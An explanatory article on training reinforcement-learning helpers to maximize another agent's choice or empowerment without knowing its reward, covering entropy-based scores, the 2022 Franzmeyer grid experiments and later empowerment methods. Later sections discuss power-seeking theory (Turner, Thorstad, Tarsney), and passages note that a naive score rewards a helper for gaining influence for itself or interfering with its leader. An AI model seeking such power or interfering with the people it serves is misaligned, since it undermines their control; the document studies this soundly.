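# Altruistic agents that maximize other agents' choice in multi-agent reinforcement learning

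## A helper that never sees its partner's reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from a numerical reward. Researchers who want one agent to help another usually reward it for the other's success. In a smaller line of work, the helper never receives the reward of the agent it assists, called the leader. Researchers instead reward the helper when the leader can reach more states or has more options, hoping that this will help the leader do better at whatever it is pursuing.

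*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) opens with the question of whether one agent can help another without knowing what the other wants. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, reports first tests of an answer. One of its examples is opening a door for somebody. The person holding the door does not need to know whether the other is late for a meeting or looking for the toilet, because an open door helps in both cases. It also does not hinder someone who meant to stay in the corridor.

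The door scenario is also a test environment, laid out as a small grid of cells. The leader starts to the left of the door and the helper to the right. An apple that only the leader can eat lies beyond the door, which stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. At each step, each agent can move to a neighbouring free cell or stay put.

On a grid, a designer could tell the helper about the apple in a line of code, but human goals are harder to specify. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that they may be hard to state fully, ambiguous or even contradictory. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people also act against their stated goals, do not know their goals, or change their minds. A reward function gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair of outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues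 that people often have no such ranking and construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go. If that is right, the reward function a designer would like to give the helper may not exist.

Programmers who work with language models face a common version of this problem. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes an assistant that suggests a large block of code. The user accepts it, then spends time fixing it because one part rests on a wrong assumption. The assistant could ask first, but questions interrupt the user's work.

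The early tests only partly reflect this motive. The leaders in the 2022 experiments are programs, each with one fixed, simple reward. The experiments can show whether a helper copes with not knowing a goal, but they provide little evidence about helping someone whose goals are muddled.

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) call their helper altruistic, starting from the ordinary sense of altruism as behaviour that is meant to benefit others and sometimes requires sacrifice. Their helper has almost nothing to sacrifice because it has no aims of its own, though in one environment it incurs a small penalty for leaving the playing field. Multi-agent research often uses the word differently. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent its own reward plus a weight on the rewards of others: 1 if it values others' welfare as much as its own, 0 if it is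 selfish, and a negative value if it is hostile. Using such a weight requires access to other agents' rewards, which Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper doesn't have. They call it altruistic because its reward measures the leader's situation, which doesn't imply that the helper makes sacrifices or feels sympathy.

### The shared environment

The formal setting is a Markov game, which extends the standard model of a single learning agent to several agents. It has a set of states, a distribution over starting states and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions, a reward function $r_i$ and a discount factor $\gamma_i$. At every time step all agents act, each receives its reward $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and the environment moves from state $s$ to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and actions.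 In the door grid, a state records where both agents stand, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there.

The transition probabilities depend on both agents' actions, and the helper can influence the leader only through them. The helper cannot move the leader, but by standing on the switch it can change where a step to the right takes the leader.

An agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards,

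$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each later step relative to the one before. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the grid helper with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.1. At 0.7, a reward three steps away keeps about a third of its value, and at 0.1 it keeps a thousandth. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also describes a discounting agent as acting as if the interaction had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at the next step. A helper with a discount factor of 0.1 therefore acts as if the game had a 90 per cent chance of ending after every move, so it has little reason to walk to a distant switch.

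Both agents in the grid learn by Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and nothing in the way, the value of the step onto the apple settles at 1, the step before it at 0.9 and the one before that at 0.81, so even far from the apple, the highest-valued actions lead towards it.

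A leader that always took the action with the highest value would be perfectly predictable. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume instead that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the leader acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always taking the best action. With $\beta = 2$ and two actions worth 1 and 0.5, it takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. The paper justifies this assumption by arguing that policies with some randomness are more robust and often do better when agents cannot observe everything. The randomness is also needed because the paper's scores for choice measure how widely the leader's future states spread out under its own policy. If the leader were fully predictable and the grid had no randomness of its own, there would be no spread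 anywhere for the helper to increase.

The assumption is weaker as a model of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors, such as framing effects and misjudged probabilities, are systematic, so random noise around the best action does not capture them.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory supplies the unit for this spread. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is its average unpredictability in bits:

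$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

If the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four cells, the entropy of its position is 2 bits. If the probabilities are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, the entropy is 1.75 bits. If the leader is certain to end up in one cell, the entropy is zero. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) illustrates the 1.75-bit case with coloured marbles.

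Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is the amount by which observing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Suppose again that four cells are equally likely, and that knowing the leader's action narrows them to two. Uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the action carries 1 bit of information about the outcome.

Entropy and mutual information can differ. Suppose the floor moves the leader to one of four cells with equal probability, whatever the leader does. The entropy of its position is 2 bits, but the mutual information between its actions and its position is zero. The choice scores in the 2022 paper use entropy or a count of states. Empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions can determine its future state, uses mutual information.

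### What each helper receives

A reward-sharing helper receives the leader's reward. When the leader eats the apple, both agents get +1, and the helper learns by trial and error which of its movements tend to precede that event. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this helper "supervised" and compare their own helper against it. The supervised helper has the most direct information of any helper, but it requires someone who can specify the leader's reward.

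A goal-inferring helper has to rely on its partner's behaviour to identify the goal. Most of this research uses the assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines as a Markov game in which a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person can observe the parameters that determine it. The assistant starts with a set of candidate goals and revises their probabilities as the person acts. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, a robot helping to build a shape out of blocks updates its belief about the target shape after each human move.

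A helper can use Bayes' rule to infer which apple the leader wants. In a grid with one apple on the left and one on the right, the helper starts by considering each equally likely. If a Boltzmann-rational leader steps towards its own apple 73 per cent of the time and away from it otherwise, one step to the right raises the probability that it wants the right-hand apple from 50 to 73 per cent, and a second raises it to 88 per cent.

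This approach works only as well as its list of candidate goals and its model of how people act. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues argued in *AvE* (2020), the closest forerunner of the 2022 paper, that goal inference breaks down when the list is too long or omits the true goal. Length has since become less of an obstacle. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20, and it reduced the number of actions that human players needed. The assistant could not observe the goal while acting, but its designers had to supply plausible goals and matching rewards beforehand. They trained it on example houses with a simulated builder, and rewarded it for every block that brought the structure closer to the target house. A wrong list of goals or a wrong model of the person is still a risk.

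Du and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a robot that operates four doors. A person is heading for door C, and a robot that guesses the person's goal mistakenly settles on B. A robot that aims to widen the person's control over the environment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. The robot aims to increase the number of different outcomes the person can reach, and the number of open doors is only a rough guide to that.

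The choice-maximizing helper in the 2022 paper uses no candidate goals. On the grid, it observes both agents' positions, the state of the door and whether the apple is still there. It uses a running record of these transitions to estimate how likely the leader is to move from each state to each other state, then computes its own reward, the choice score, from those estimates. It observes the apple disappearing but receives no signal that this is good. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) note in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that this calculation is simpler than empowerment because it uses only the leader's states and not its actions. The helper also doesn't need a simulator to try out what the leader might do.

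That description fits the grid, but in two larger environments, a foraging game and a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy. They did this so that errors in estimating the policy would not affect the test. In the foraging game, they derived the policy from Q-values that the leader had learned from its own reward. The helper never received that reward, but its training signal depended on it indirectly. Outside the laboratory, a helper would have to learn the leader's policy by observation.

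### The standard of success

Franzmeyer and colleagues evaluate a helper by how well the leader achieves its own goal, regardless of what the helper was trained on. On the grid, they check whether the leader gets the apple. In the foraging game, they measure the leader's reward, and in tag, they count how many times per episode pursuers catch the leader. In another environment, where the helper gives resources to two consumers with different tastes, the measure is how often a consumer reaches for something that is not there.

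The helper's own reward does not affect its evaluation. A helper that maximizes the choice score still fails if the leader never reaches the apple. Helpers with very different training signals can therefore be compared on the same scale.

The standard works only when the experimenters know the leader's reward, as they do in a simulation, where they wrote it. Du and colleagues also tested people, and made sure they knew the goal by assigning it: landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. Experimenters don't have this knowledge about a person going about an ordinary day, which is the setting where the case for choice-maximizing helpers is supposed to be strongest.

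The leader's reward also doesn't measure how the helper helps. Du and colleagues imagine a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. One robot clears a path, and another picks the person up and carries them through. If the reward measures only whether the person reaches the far end, both robots score the same, even though only the first lets the person walk through on their own. The reward also leaves out bystanders, the agents the helper isn't trying to help. A helper that took the last free meeting room for its leader would not score lower for it, so Yang and colleagues had to measure the effect on bystanders separately.

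## Measuring another agent's choice and training a helper on it

Franzmeyer and colleagues score the leader's choice by how many different states the leader may reach within a set number of steps. They define the score in three ways, which can differ on which situation gives the leader more choice.

### From a count to an entropy

Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach with positive probability after $n$ steps:

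$$DC^n_L(s_t) = |\,\mathrm{range}(s_{t+n} \mid s_t)\,|$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $s_{t+n}$ is the state $n$ steps later, where $n$ is called the horizon. The range of a random quantity is the set of values it takes with positive probability, and the bars denote the number of values in that set. For now, "state" can mean just the leader's position.

Suppose a leader at a crossing moves at random and is equally likely to enter any of four cells next. At a horizon of 1, its discrete choice is 4. If obstacles leave only two equally likely cells, its discrete choice is 2.

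A count is easy to interpret, but it doesn't reflect how likely each state is. A cell that the leader enters once in a thousand moves adds as much to the count as the cell where it nearly always ends up. The leader on the grid is Boltzmann-rational, so it occasionally takes even its worst action, and the count includes everywhere it could physically go. Of the three scores, discrete choice therefore depends least on what the leader wants. It is also the hardest to use outside a small grid. In a continuous space, the leader can usually reach infinitely many positions whether a door is open or closed, so a count can't distinguish the two cases.

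Entropic choice replaces the count with the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps:

$$EC^n_L(s_t) = H(s_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

Entropic choice is 2 bits at the crossing with four equally likely cells, and 1 bit when there are only two. If the leader at the open crossing goes straight on 97 per cent of the time and takes each of the other three options 1 per cent of the time, its discrete choice is still 4, but its entropic choice falls to about 0.24 bits.

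The entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, derives this from Jensen's inequality. For logarithms, the inequality states that an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{1}{p(x)} = \log_2 |\,\mathrm{range}(X)\,|$$

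In the last sum, every value with positive probability contributes 1, so the sum is the number of such values. The two sides are equal when all the values are equally likely, as at the crossing, where 2 bits is the logarithm of 4. The bound also holds for probabilities conditioned on an event, such as the leader currently standing in a particular cell.

Entropic choice therefore gives a lower bound on discrete choice. A leader with an entropic choice of 1.5 bits must have at least three reachable states, because two states can supply at most 1 bit. But a helper that raises the entropy doesn't necessarily raise the count, and raising the count can lower the entropy. A leader with two equally likely next cells has 1 bit. If it has three possible next cells but goes to one of them 90 per cent of the time and to each of the others 5 per cent of the time, the entropy is only about 0.57 bits. A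 helper trained on the count would prefer the three cells, while a helper trained on the entropy would prefer the two.

### Immediate choice and its assumptions

Entropic choice still requires a prediction of where the leader will be $n$ steps from now. Immediate choice avoids the prediction by using the entropy of the leader's next action:

$$IC_L(s_t) = H(\pi_L(a \mid s_t))$$

where $\pi_L$ is the leader's policy. This equals entropic choice if the horizon is one step, the leader's action fixes the next state with no randomness, and different actions lead to different states. Under those conditions, anyone who knows the action knows the next state, and anyone who knows the next state can work out the action. The two are then equally unpredictable.

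The last condition fails when walls block the leader's movement. Suppose the leader can step in four directions or stay put, and obstacles surround it. All five actions leave it in the same cell, so its one-step entropic choice is zero. But if it chooses among them uniformly at random, its immediate choice is about 2.3 bits, the maximum for five actions. A helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice would therefore have no reason to clear an obstacle.

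Randomness in the environment causes an error in the other direction. On a floor that sends the leader to one of four cells at random, a leader that always takes the same action has an immediate choice of zero and an entropic choice of 2 bits.

Immediate choice takes little enough computation to use in large environments, because it requires only the leader's action probabilities in the current state. Franzmeyer and colleagues used it in the foraging game and the game of tag, where estimating a distribution over states many steps ahead was impractical.

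### What the helper maximizes

The helper looks for a policy that makes the leader's choice large over time. Writing $C_L$ for whichever of the scores is in use, and the subscript $h$ for the helper, its objective is

$$\pi_h^* = \arg\max_{\pi_h}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_h^{\,t}\, C_L(s_t)\right]$$

This is the usual discounted sum, with the leader's choice in place of a reward for completing a task.

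The objective has two separate time settings. The horizon $n$ in $C_L$ determines how many of the leader's future steps count towards the score in a given state. The helper's discount factor $\gamma_h$ reduces the weight of scores from later states, so a long horizon doesn't make up for a low discount factor.

Suppose the helper is four moves from the switch, and opening the door would add 1 bit to the leader's choice at every step from then on. The discounted gain is $\gamma_h^4/(1-\gamma_h)$. At a discount factor of 0.7 this is about 0.8 bits, and at 0.1 it is about 0.0001 bits. At 0.1, the helper would not walk to the switch if a single step slightly reduced the leader's choice, for example by putting the helper in the leader's way.

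### Taking the helper's own movements out of the score

In a game with two agents, the state includes both positions. If the helper's reward is the entropy of the future state, the helper can raise that reward by making its own position less predictable.

If a leader is shut in a single cell while a helper wanders, and the helper's next position is equally likely to be any of four cells, the entropy of their joint state is 2 bits, all of it from the helper. If the helper instead stood still on a switch that opened the leader's cell, giving the leader two equally likely positions, the joint entropy would be only 1 bit, so a helper rewarded for joint entropy would leave the leader locked in.

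Franzmeyer and colleagues deal with this by conditioning the entropy on the helper's actions over the same period:

$$EC^n_L(s_t) = H(s_{t+n} \mid a_h^{t:t+n-1},\, s_t)$$

The symbol $a_h^{t:t+n-1}$ stands for the helper's next $n$ actions. Given those actions, the wandering helper's position is no longer uncertain, so the only remaining entropy is the leader's. Wandering now scores 0 bits and standing on the switch scores 1 bit.

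The chain rule for entropy gives another way to read the formula. As Galvin sets it out, the entropy of a pair of quantities is the entropy of one plus the entropy of the other given the first. Applied here, it yields

$$EC^n_L(s_t) = H(s_{t+n},\, a_h^{t:t+n-1} \mid s_t) - H(a_h^{t:t+n-1} \mid s_t)$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the future state and the helper's actions together, and the second subtracts the unpredictability of the helper's actions. The result is 2 − 2 = 0 bits for the wandering helper and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the helper on the switch.

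Computing the entropy of the leader's position alone, without the helper's, would stop the helper earning reward by wandering in an empty corner, but it would still reward random behaviour at the switch. If the leader always tries to step through the door and the helper opens it on a coin toss, the leader gets through half the time and otherwise stays where it was, so its position has an entropy of 1 bit. All of this entropy comes from the coin, since the leader does the same thing every time, so the score is zero once it is conditional on the helper's actions.

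Galvin also proves that conditioning never raises entropy on average, so the corrected score is never higher than the naive one. The two scores differ by the mutual information between the helper's actions and the future state. The naive score therefore includes the helper's own influence over the environment as well as the leader's choice, and an agent trained on it would be pursuing some power for itself.

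The exact correction takes a lot of computation because a conditional entropy is a probability-weighted average over everything the helper might do in the next $n$ steps. With five actions per step, there are 125 possible sequences over three steps and about 244 million over twelve. On the grid, Franzmeyer and colleagues assume instead that the helper stays where it is.

### Training on the grid

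The leader learns first, using Q-learning on its own reward for 300,000 steps while the helper moves at random. The random helper sometimes steps on the switch, which gives the leader a chance to get through the door and find the apple. If the helper had stayed in a corner, the leader could not have learned what was behind the door.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then freeze the leader, which keeps acting but stops updating its values. It now chooses among its actions with fixed probabilities in each state. For the helper, the leader is therefore part of an environment with stable rules, where Q-learning works best.

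While both agents move around the grid, the helper records each transition and uses the record to estimate a transition matrix for each of its own possible positions $s_h$:

$$T(s_h)_{ij} = P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i,\; s_h)$$

The estimate is a proportion. If the leader has been in cell $i$ a hundred times while the helper stood on the switch, and moved to cell $j$ forty of those times, the entry is 0.4.

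To look $n$ steps ahead, the helper raises the matrix to the power $n$. Row $i$ of $T(s_h)^n$ is the probability distribution over the leader's state $n$ steps after being in state $i$, provided the helper has not moved. The discrete choice is the number of entries above zero in that row, and the entropic choice is the row's entropy.

A corridor of three cells is small enough to work through by hand. A door separates the second cell from the third and stays open while the helper is on a switch elsewhere. The leader steps left or right with equal probability and stays put if something is in the way. With the rows and columns in order of the cells, the matrices are

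$$T_{\text{closed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{open}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A leader in the first cell then has the following choice:

| Horizon | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 states, 1 bit | 2 states, 1 bit |
| 2 steps | 2 states, 1 bit | 3 states, 1.5 bits |
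| 3 steps | 2 states, 1 bit | 3 states, 1.56 bits |

At a horizon of 1, the helper has no reason to open the door, even when the leader stands right next to it. With the door closed, the leader either steps back or bumps into it and stays. With the door open, the leader either steps back or goes through, so it has two possible next cells in both cases. The open door raises the score only at a horizon of 2 or more.

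The helper then trains by ordinary Q-learning. After each step, it computes the leader's choice in the state just reached, uses that as the reward, and updates the Q-table entry for the action it took. It keeps adding transitions to its record, so the matrix and the reward become more accurate as training continues. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran each setup ten times and got the same outcome every time.

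Small samples bias the entropy estimate downwards. If the leader's next cell is equally likely to be any of four, the true entropy is 2 bits, but the estimate is zero after one observation and averages 0.75 bits after two. Early in training, the helper's reward therefore tends to be higher in situations it has watched often, whether or not they offer the leader more choice. On a small grid, hundreds of thousands of steps remove most of this bias, but a robot in a house would meet many situations only once or twice, so its estimates for them would stay biased.

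The assumption that the helper stands still also affects what it can learn. The helper gets full credit for the space behind the door when it is on the switch, but none when it is one step away. Taking that step is worthwhile because the discount factor gives weight to future scores. If the leader has to pass through two doors, and the helper can hold open only one at a time, the score at the first door leaves out everything behind the second. The helper can still learn to walk from one switch to the other, because its objective adds up scores over time, but it gets no early signal that the leader has to pass through both doors.

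Any estimate of this kind has to assume something about the other agents. Yang and colleagues, who train helpers on the leader's empowerment, estimate it by sampling possible futures three steps ahead in a simulator, assuming that the bystander moves at random during those steps. They suggest that this assumption is why the helper rarely gained from freezing the bystander in place, since the helper had already allowed for the bystander's movements.

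### When both agents learn at once

Freezing the leader's policy simplifies the experiment, but it is unrealistic because people change what they do when a helper is around. For example, someone whose helper always opens the door may stop carrying a key.

Learning is harder for the helper if the leader is learning too. The helper's record then mixes the leader's old behaviour with its new behaviour, so the transition matrix lags behind what the leader currently does. The reward for standing on the switch can change during training even though the grid hasn't. The agents may also get stuck, with the leader never learning to approach the door because the helper has not learned to open it, and the helper gaining little from opening a door that the leader never approaches.

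Franzmeyer and colleagues checked for this by training both agents at the same time, and the outcomes on the grid did not change. Pretraining is therefore convenient in these environments, but the results do not depend on it.

However, the check covers an easy case. Each leader had one simple reward and a few cells to explore, so its behaviour could settle quickly. We can infer little from it about a leader that keeps acquiring new goals, or one that learns to rely on the helper in ways that change what the helper should do.

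### What "without access to the reward" means

On the grid, the helper uses only observed transitions, the same information a person watching the leader would have. The leader's reward still has an effect because it shaped the behaviour that the helper observes. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the same matrix estimator in the environment where the helper distributes resources to two consumers.

This kind of matrix becomes unmanageable in larger environments. A grid with 144 free cells needs a 144-by-144 matrix for each of the helper's 144 positions, or about three million entries in total, before counting doors, apples or additional agents. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore computed immediate choice from the leader's policy in the foraging game and in tag.

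In the foraging game, they turned the leader's Q-values into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula and used the entropy of those probabilities as the helper's reward. In tag, they used the leader's actor networks, which map what an agent observes to its actions. They took the median over five pretrained actor networks, which presumably made the score less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them.

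The helper could not infer the leader's goal from this entropy. If the leader's apple moved from the left side of a symmetrical grid to the right, the entropy in the middle would be the same. But the entropy does depend on the size of the rewards. When the leader has $\beta = 2$ and two actions worth 1 and 0.5, the entropy of its next action is 0.84 bits. If the designer doubles every reward, the Q-values become 2 and 1, the leader chooses the better action 88 per cent of the time instead of 73, and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. The leader's measured choice has fallen by more than a third, even though it has the same two actions and still prefers the same one.

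The same calculation applies when one action becomes much more valuable to the leader than the others, for instance because the leader is right next to its goal. Its next action is then easy to predict, so its immediate choice is low. This can give the helper a reason to interfere with a leader that already strongly prefers one action.

Direct access to the policy also gives the helper an exact score in every state, including states the leader has hardly ever visited. An observer would need many visits to a state to estimate the same probabilities. The results in the two larger games are therefore evidence about what a helper can do with a perfect measurement of immediate choice, but they don't show that a helper could obtain that measurement by watching the leader.

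### Learning the signal from observation

An observer might estimate the leader's policy by training a neural network on recorded pairs of states and actions to predict the leader's action from the state, and then compute the entropy of the network's predictions. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe this approach but did not use such a network in their experiments.

Methods for modelling other agents already existed. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) trains an agent to form a compact description of others from its own local observations. The agent needs to see what the others observe and do during training, but not afterwards. A simulator can easily supply that information, but a household robot does not have access to what its owner sees.

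Such a model also has to estimate the probability of each action accurately, including actions the leader seldom takes, rather than just predict the most likely one. Suppose the leader turns left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent. A model that predicts "left" with 99 per cent confidence correctly identifies the more likely action, but it gives an entropy of about 0.08 bits when the true value is 0.97. This overconfidence would distort the helper's reward.

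*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* went further towards learning the signal from interaction. Its score is a form of empowerment. Computing the score directly would require the leader's policy, which the paper treats as unavailable, so the method learns it from recorded states and actions.

It does this with three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. One takes the current state and both agents' actions, another takes the state and only the helper's action, and the last takes a later state. Training pairs each recorded moment with a state that followed it, and adjusts the networks so that true pairs score higher than mismatched ones. Researchers call this contrastive learning. Apart from a constant, the trained networks give the helper the quantity

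$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a_h, a_L)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a_h)}$$

where $s^+$ is the later state and $a_L$ the leader's action. If the leader's action made the later state four times as likely, the ratio is 4, or 2 bits. The helper receives this as its reward. The unknown constant does no harm, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

This method picks the later state from a random number of steps ahead, with short gaps more common than long ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap averages about ten steps. The helper therefore gets some credit for distant effects without the need to choose a fixed horizon $n$.

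The researchers tested the method on a grid where the helper moves blocks out of the way of a simulated human. With two blocks, it reached about the same reward as the earlier method of Du and colleagues but learned more slowly. On harder versions with up to ten blocks, it did clearly better, while the earlier method did worse than a helper acting at random. They also tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using images as input and a simulated cook trained to imitate recorded human play. In a cramped kitchen, the average score was 91 with their helper, 69 with a random helper and 5 with the method of Du and colleagues. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the gain over a random helper was much smaller, with scores of 8.4 and 6.0.

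The 2024 results show that a helper can learn a useful signal from interaction data in a setting too large for a transition matrix. But the signal requires a record of the leader's actions, which the 2022 grid helper did not need. A camera may show that a person has moved from the table to the sink, but it's less clear what should count as the person's action at each moment. The paper names this as one of its main limitations. The helper also learns by trial and error alongside its partner, so a real person would have to put up with its early mistakes. The researchers have not tested the method with real people.

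## Why more choice might serve an unknown goal

The case for rewarding a helper for giving its leader more choice comes from the instrumental-convergence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. AI safety researchers usually discuss this as a danger, because a machine that seeks these things for itself could come into conflict with people.

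Franzmeyer and colleagues reason that if some subgoals serve nearly every goal, a helper can assist another agent with those subgoals without knowing that agent's goal. They speculate that the ability to reach many future states is among the most general of these subgoals. It covers survival, since a destroyed agent stays in one state forever, and acquiring resources wherever an action requires them.

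For this to produce a useful helper, five claims have to hold:

1. Agents with different goals share some useful subgoals.
2. Keeping many future states reachable is one of them.
3. An advantage that an agent would seek for itself also benefits it when another agent provides it.
4. The leader can use the options it gains.
5. The score that the helper maximizes rises and falls with the leader's real options.

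Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the instrumental convergence hypothesis combines a claim about usefulness with a claim about behaviour. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank to get it. The argument for a choice-maximizing helper needs only the claim about usefulness. If an open door would benefit the leader, it doesn't matter whether the leader would have tried to open it.

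### What "most reward functions" means

The main formal support comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider a single agent choosing between two actions in an environment with finitely many states, and ask which action is optimal for more reward functions. They use "option" to mean a whole future, described by how often the agent would visit each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted.

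The theorem requires a symmetry between the sets of futures that follow two actions. Swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn every future in the smaller set into one in the larger set. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states involved.

Suppose an agent at a crossing can go left into a room it can never leave, or right into a front room. From the front room, it can either stay forever or move on to a back room and stay there. Swapping the labels of the left room and the front room turns "stay in the left room" into "stay in the front room", so the right side contains a copy of the left side's only future and one extra future.

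Now give the three rooms rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for each step the agent spends there, with a discount factor of 0.9. There are six ways to assign them:

| Left room | Front room | Back room | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Right |

Four of the six arrangements favour going right. Turner and colleagues use "most" to refer to this kind of count. They take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. The theorem states that, for any starting reward function and discount factor, at least as many of these functions favour the action with the larger set of futures as favour the other.

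The proof pairs each vote for left with a vote for right. Whenever left is better, swapping the rewards of the left room and the front room makes right better. In the example, right also gets the two votes in which the back room has the highest reward.

The theorem guarantees nothing for a particular goal. If the agent's actual rewards are those in the first row, it should go left, even though four rows favour right. The vote also gives every arrangement equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions produces many more shuffled reward functions that favour a crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit one.

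Thorstad also shows that which option most reward functions favour depends on how finely a designer divides the world into states. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down, and most reward functions favour entering a room. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it and never leaving. A helper that counts states has a similar weakness, since it would score higher for giving its leader access to a hundred identical cupboards than to one kitchen.

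The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally, whereas the leaders in the 2022 experiments sometimes take worse actions. Few environments have the exact symmetry it requires, a condition Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. They prove another result that applies more widely, but only to agents that optimize their long-run average reward.

### More options do not always mean a better route

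Turner and colleagues also define a measure of how well placed an agent is across many possible goals. They call it POWER, in capitals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from state $s$ if its reward function were $R$, and the expectation averages over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the current state. The fraction in front keeps the value from growing without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

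Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

An action that leads to more POWER can still be the worse choice for most goals. In one of the paper's counterexamples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east to a state with a POWER of 2/3. But north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour for most reward functions. A helper that steers its leader towards the positions with the most options could lengthen the leader's route in the same way.

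### Adding options and exchanging them

The case for a helper is stronger when it adds options without removing any. If the helper opens a door, an optimal leader can still do everything it could do before. The leader is therefore at least as well off for any goal that depends only on where it ends up, so there is no need to weigh possible goals against each other.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives four definitions of power for an agent whose goals are unknown. Each situation offers the agent a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could bring about. Under the simplest definition, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it has all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with a randomly chosen goal is then more likely than not to prefer that situation. A stricter definition requires the set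 of lotteries to be larger in every direction, as when extra money improves the chance of success at anything the agent might try. An agent with a random goal is then almost certain to prefer the larger set.

These definitions seldom apply, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A helper standing on one switch can't stand on another. Tarsney therefore adds two looser definitions, which let outcomes be relabelled before the comparison, much as Turner and colleagues do. They cover more cases but support weaker predictions. If one set of lotteries merely includes a relabelled copy of another, an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to prefer the first set as the second, but may not be more likely to.

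Even these definitions leave some pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proves that no definition can rank them all and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. The proof compares two situations, shown here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers the first situation, because it can be certain of a good outcome instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, because it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

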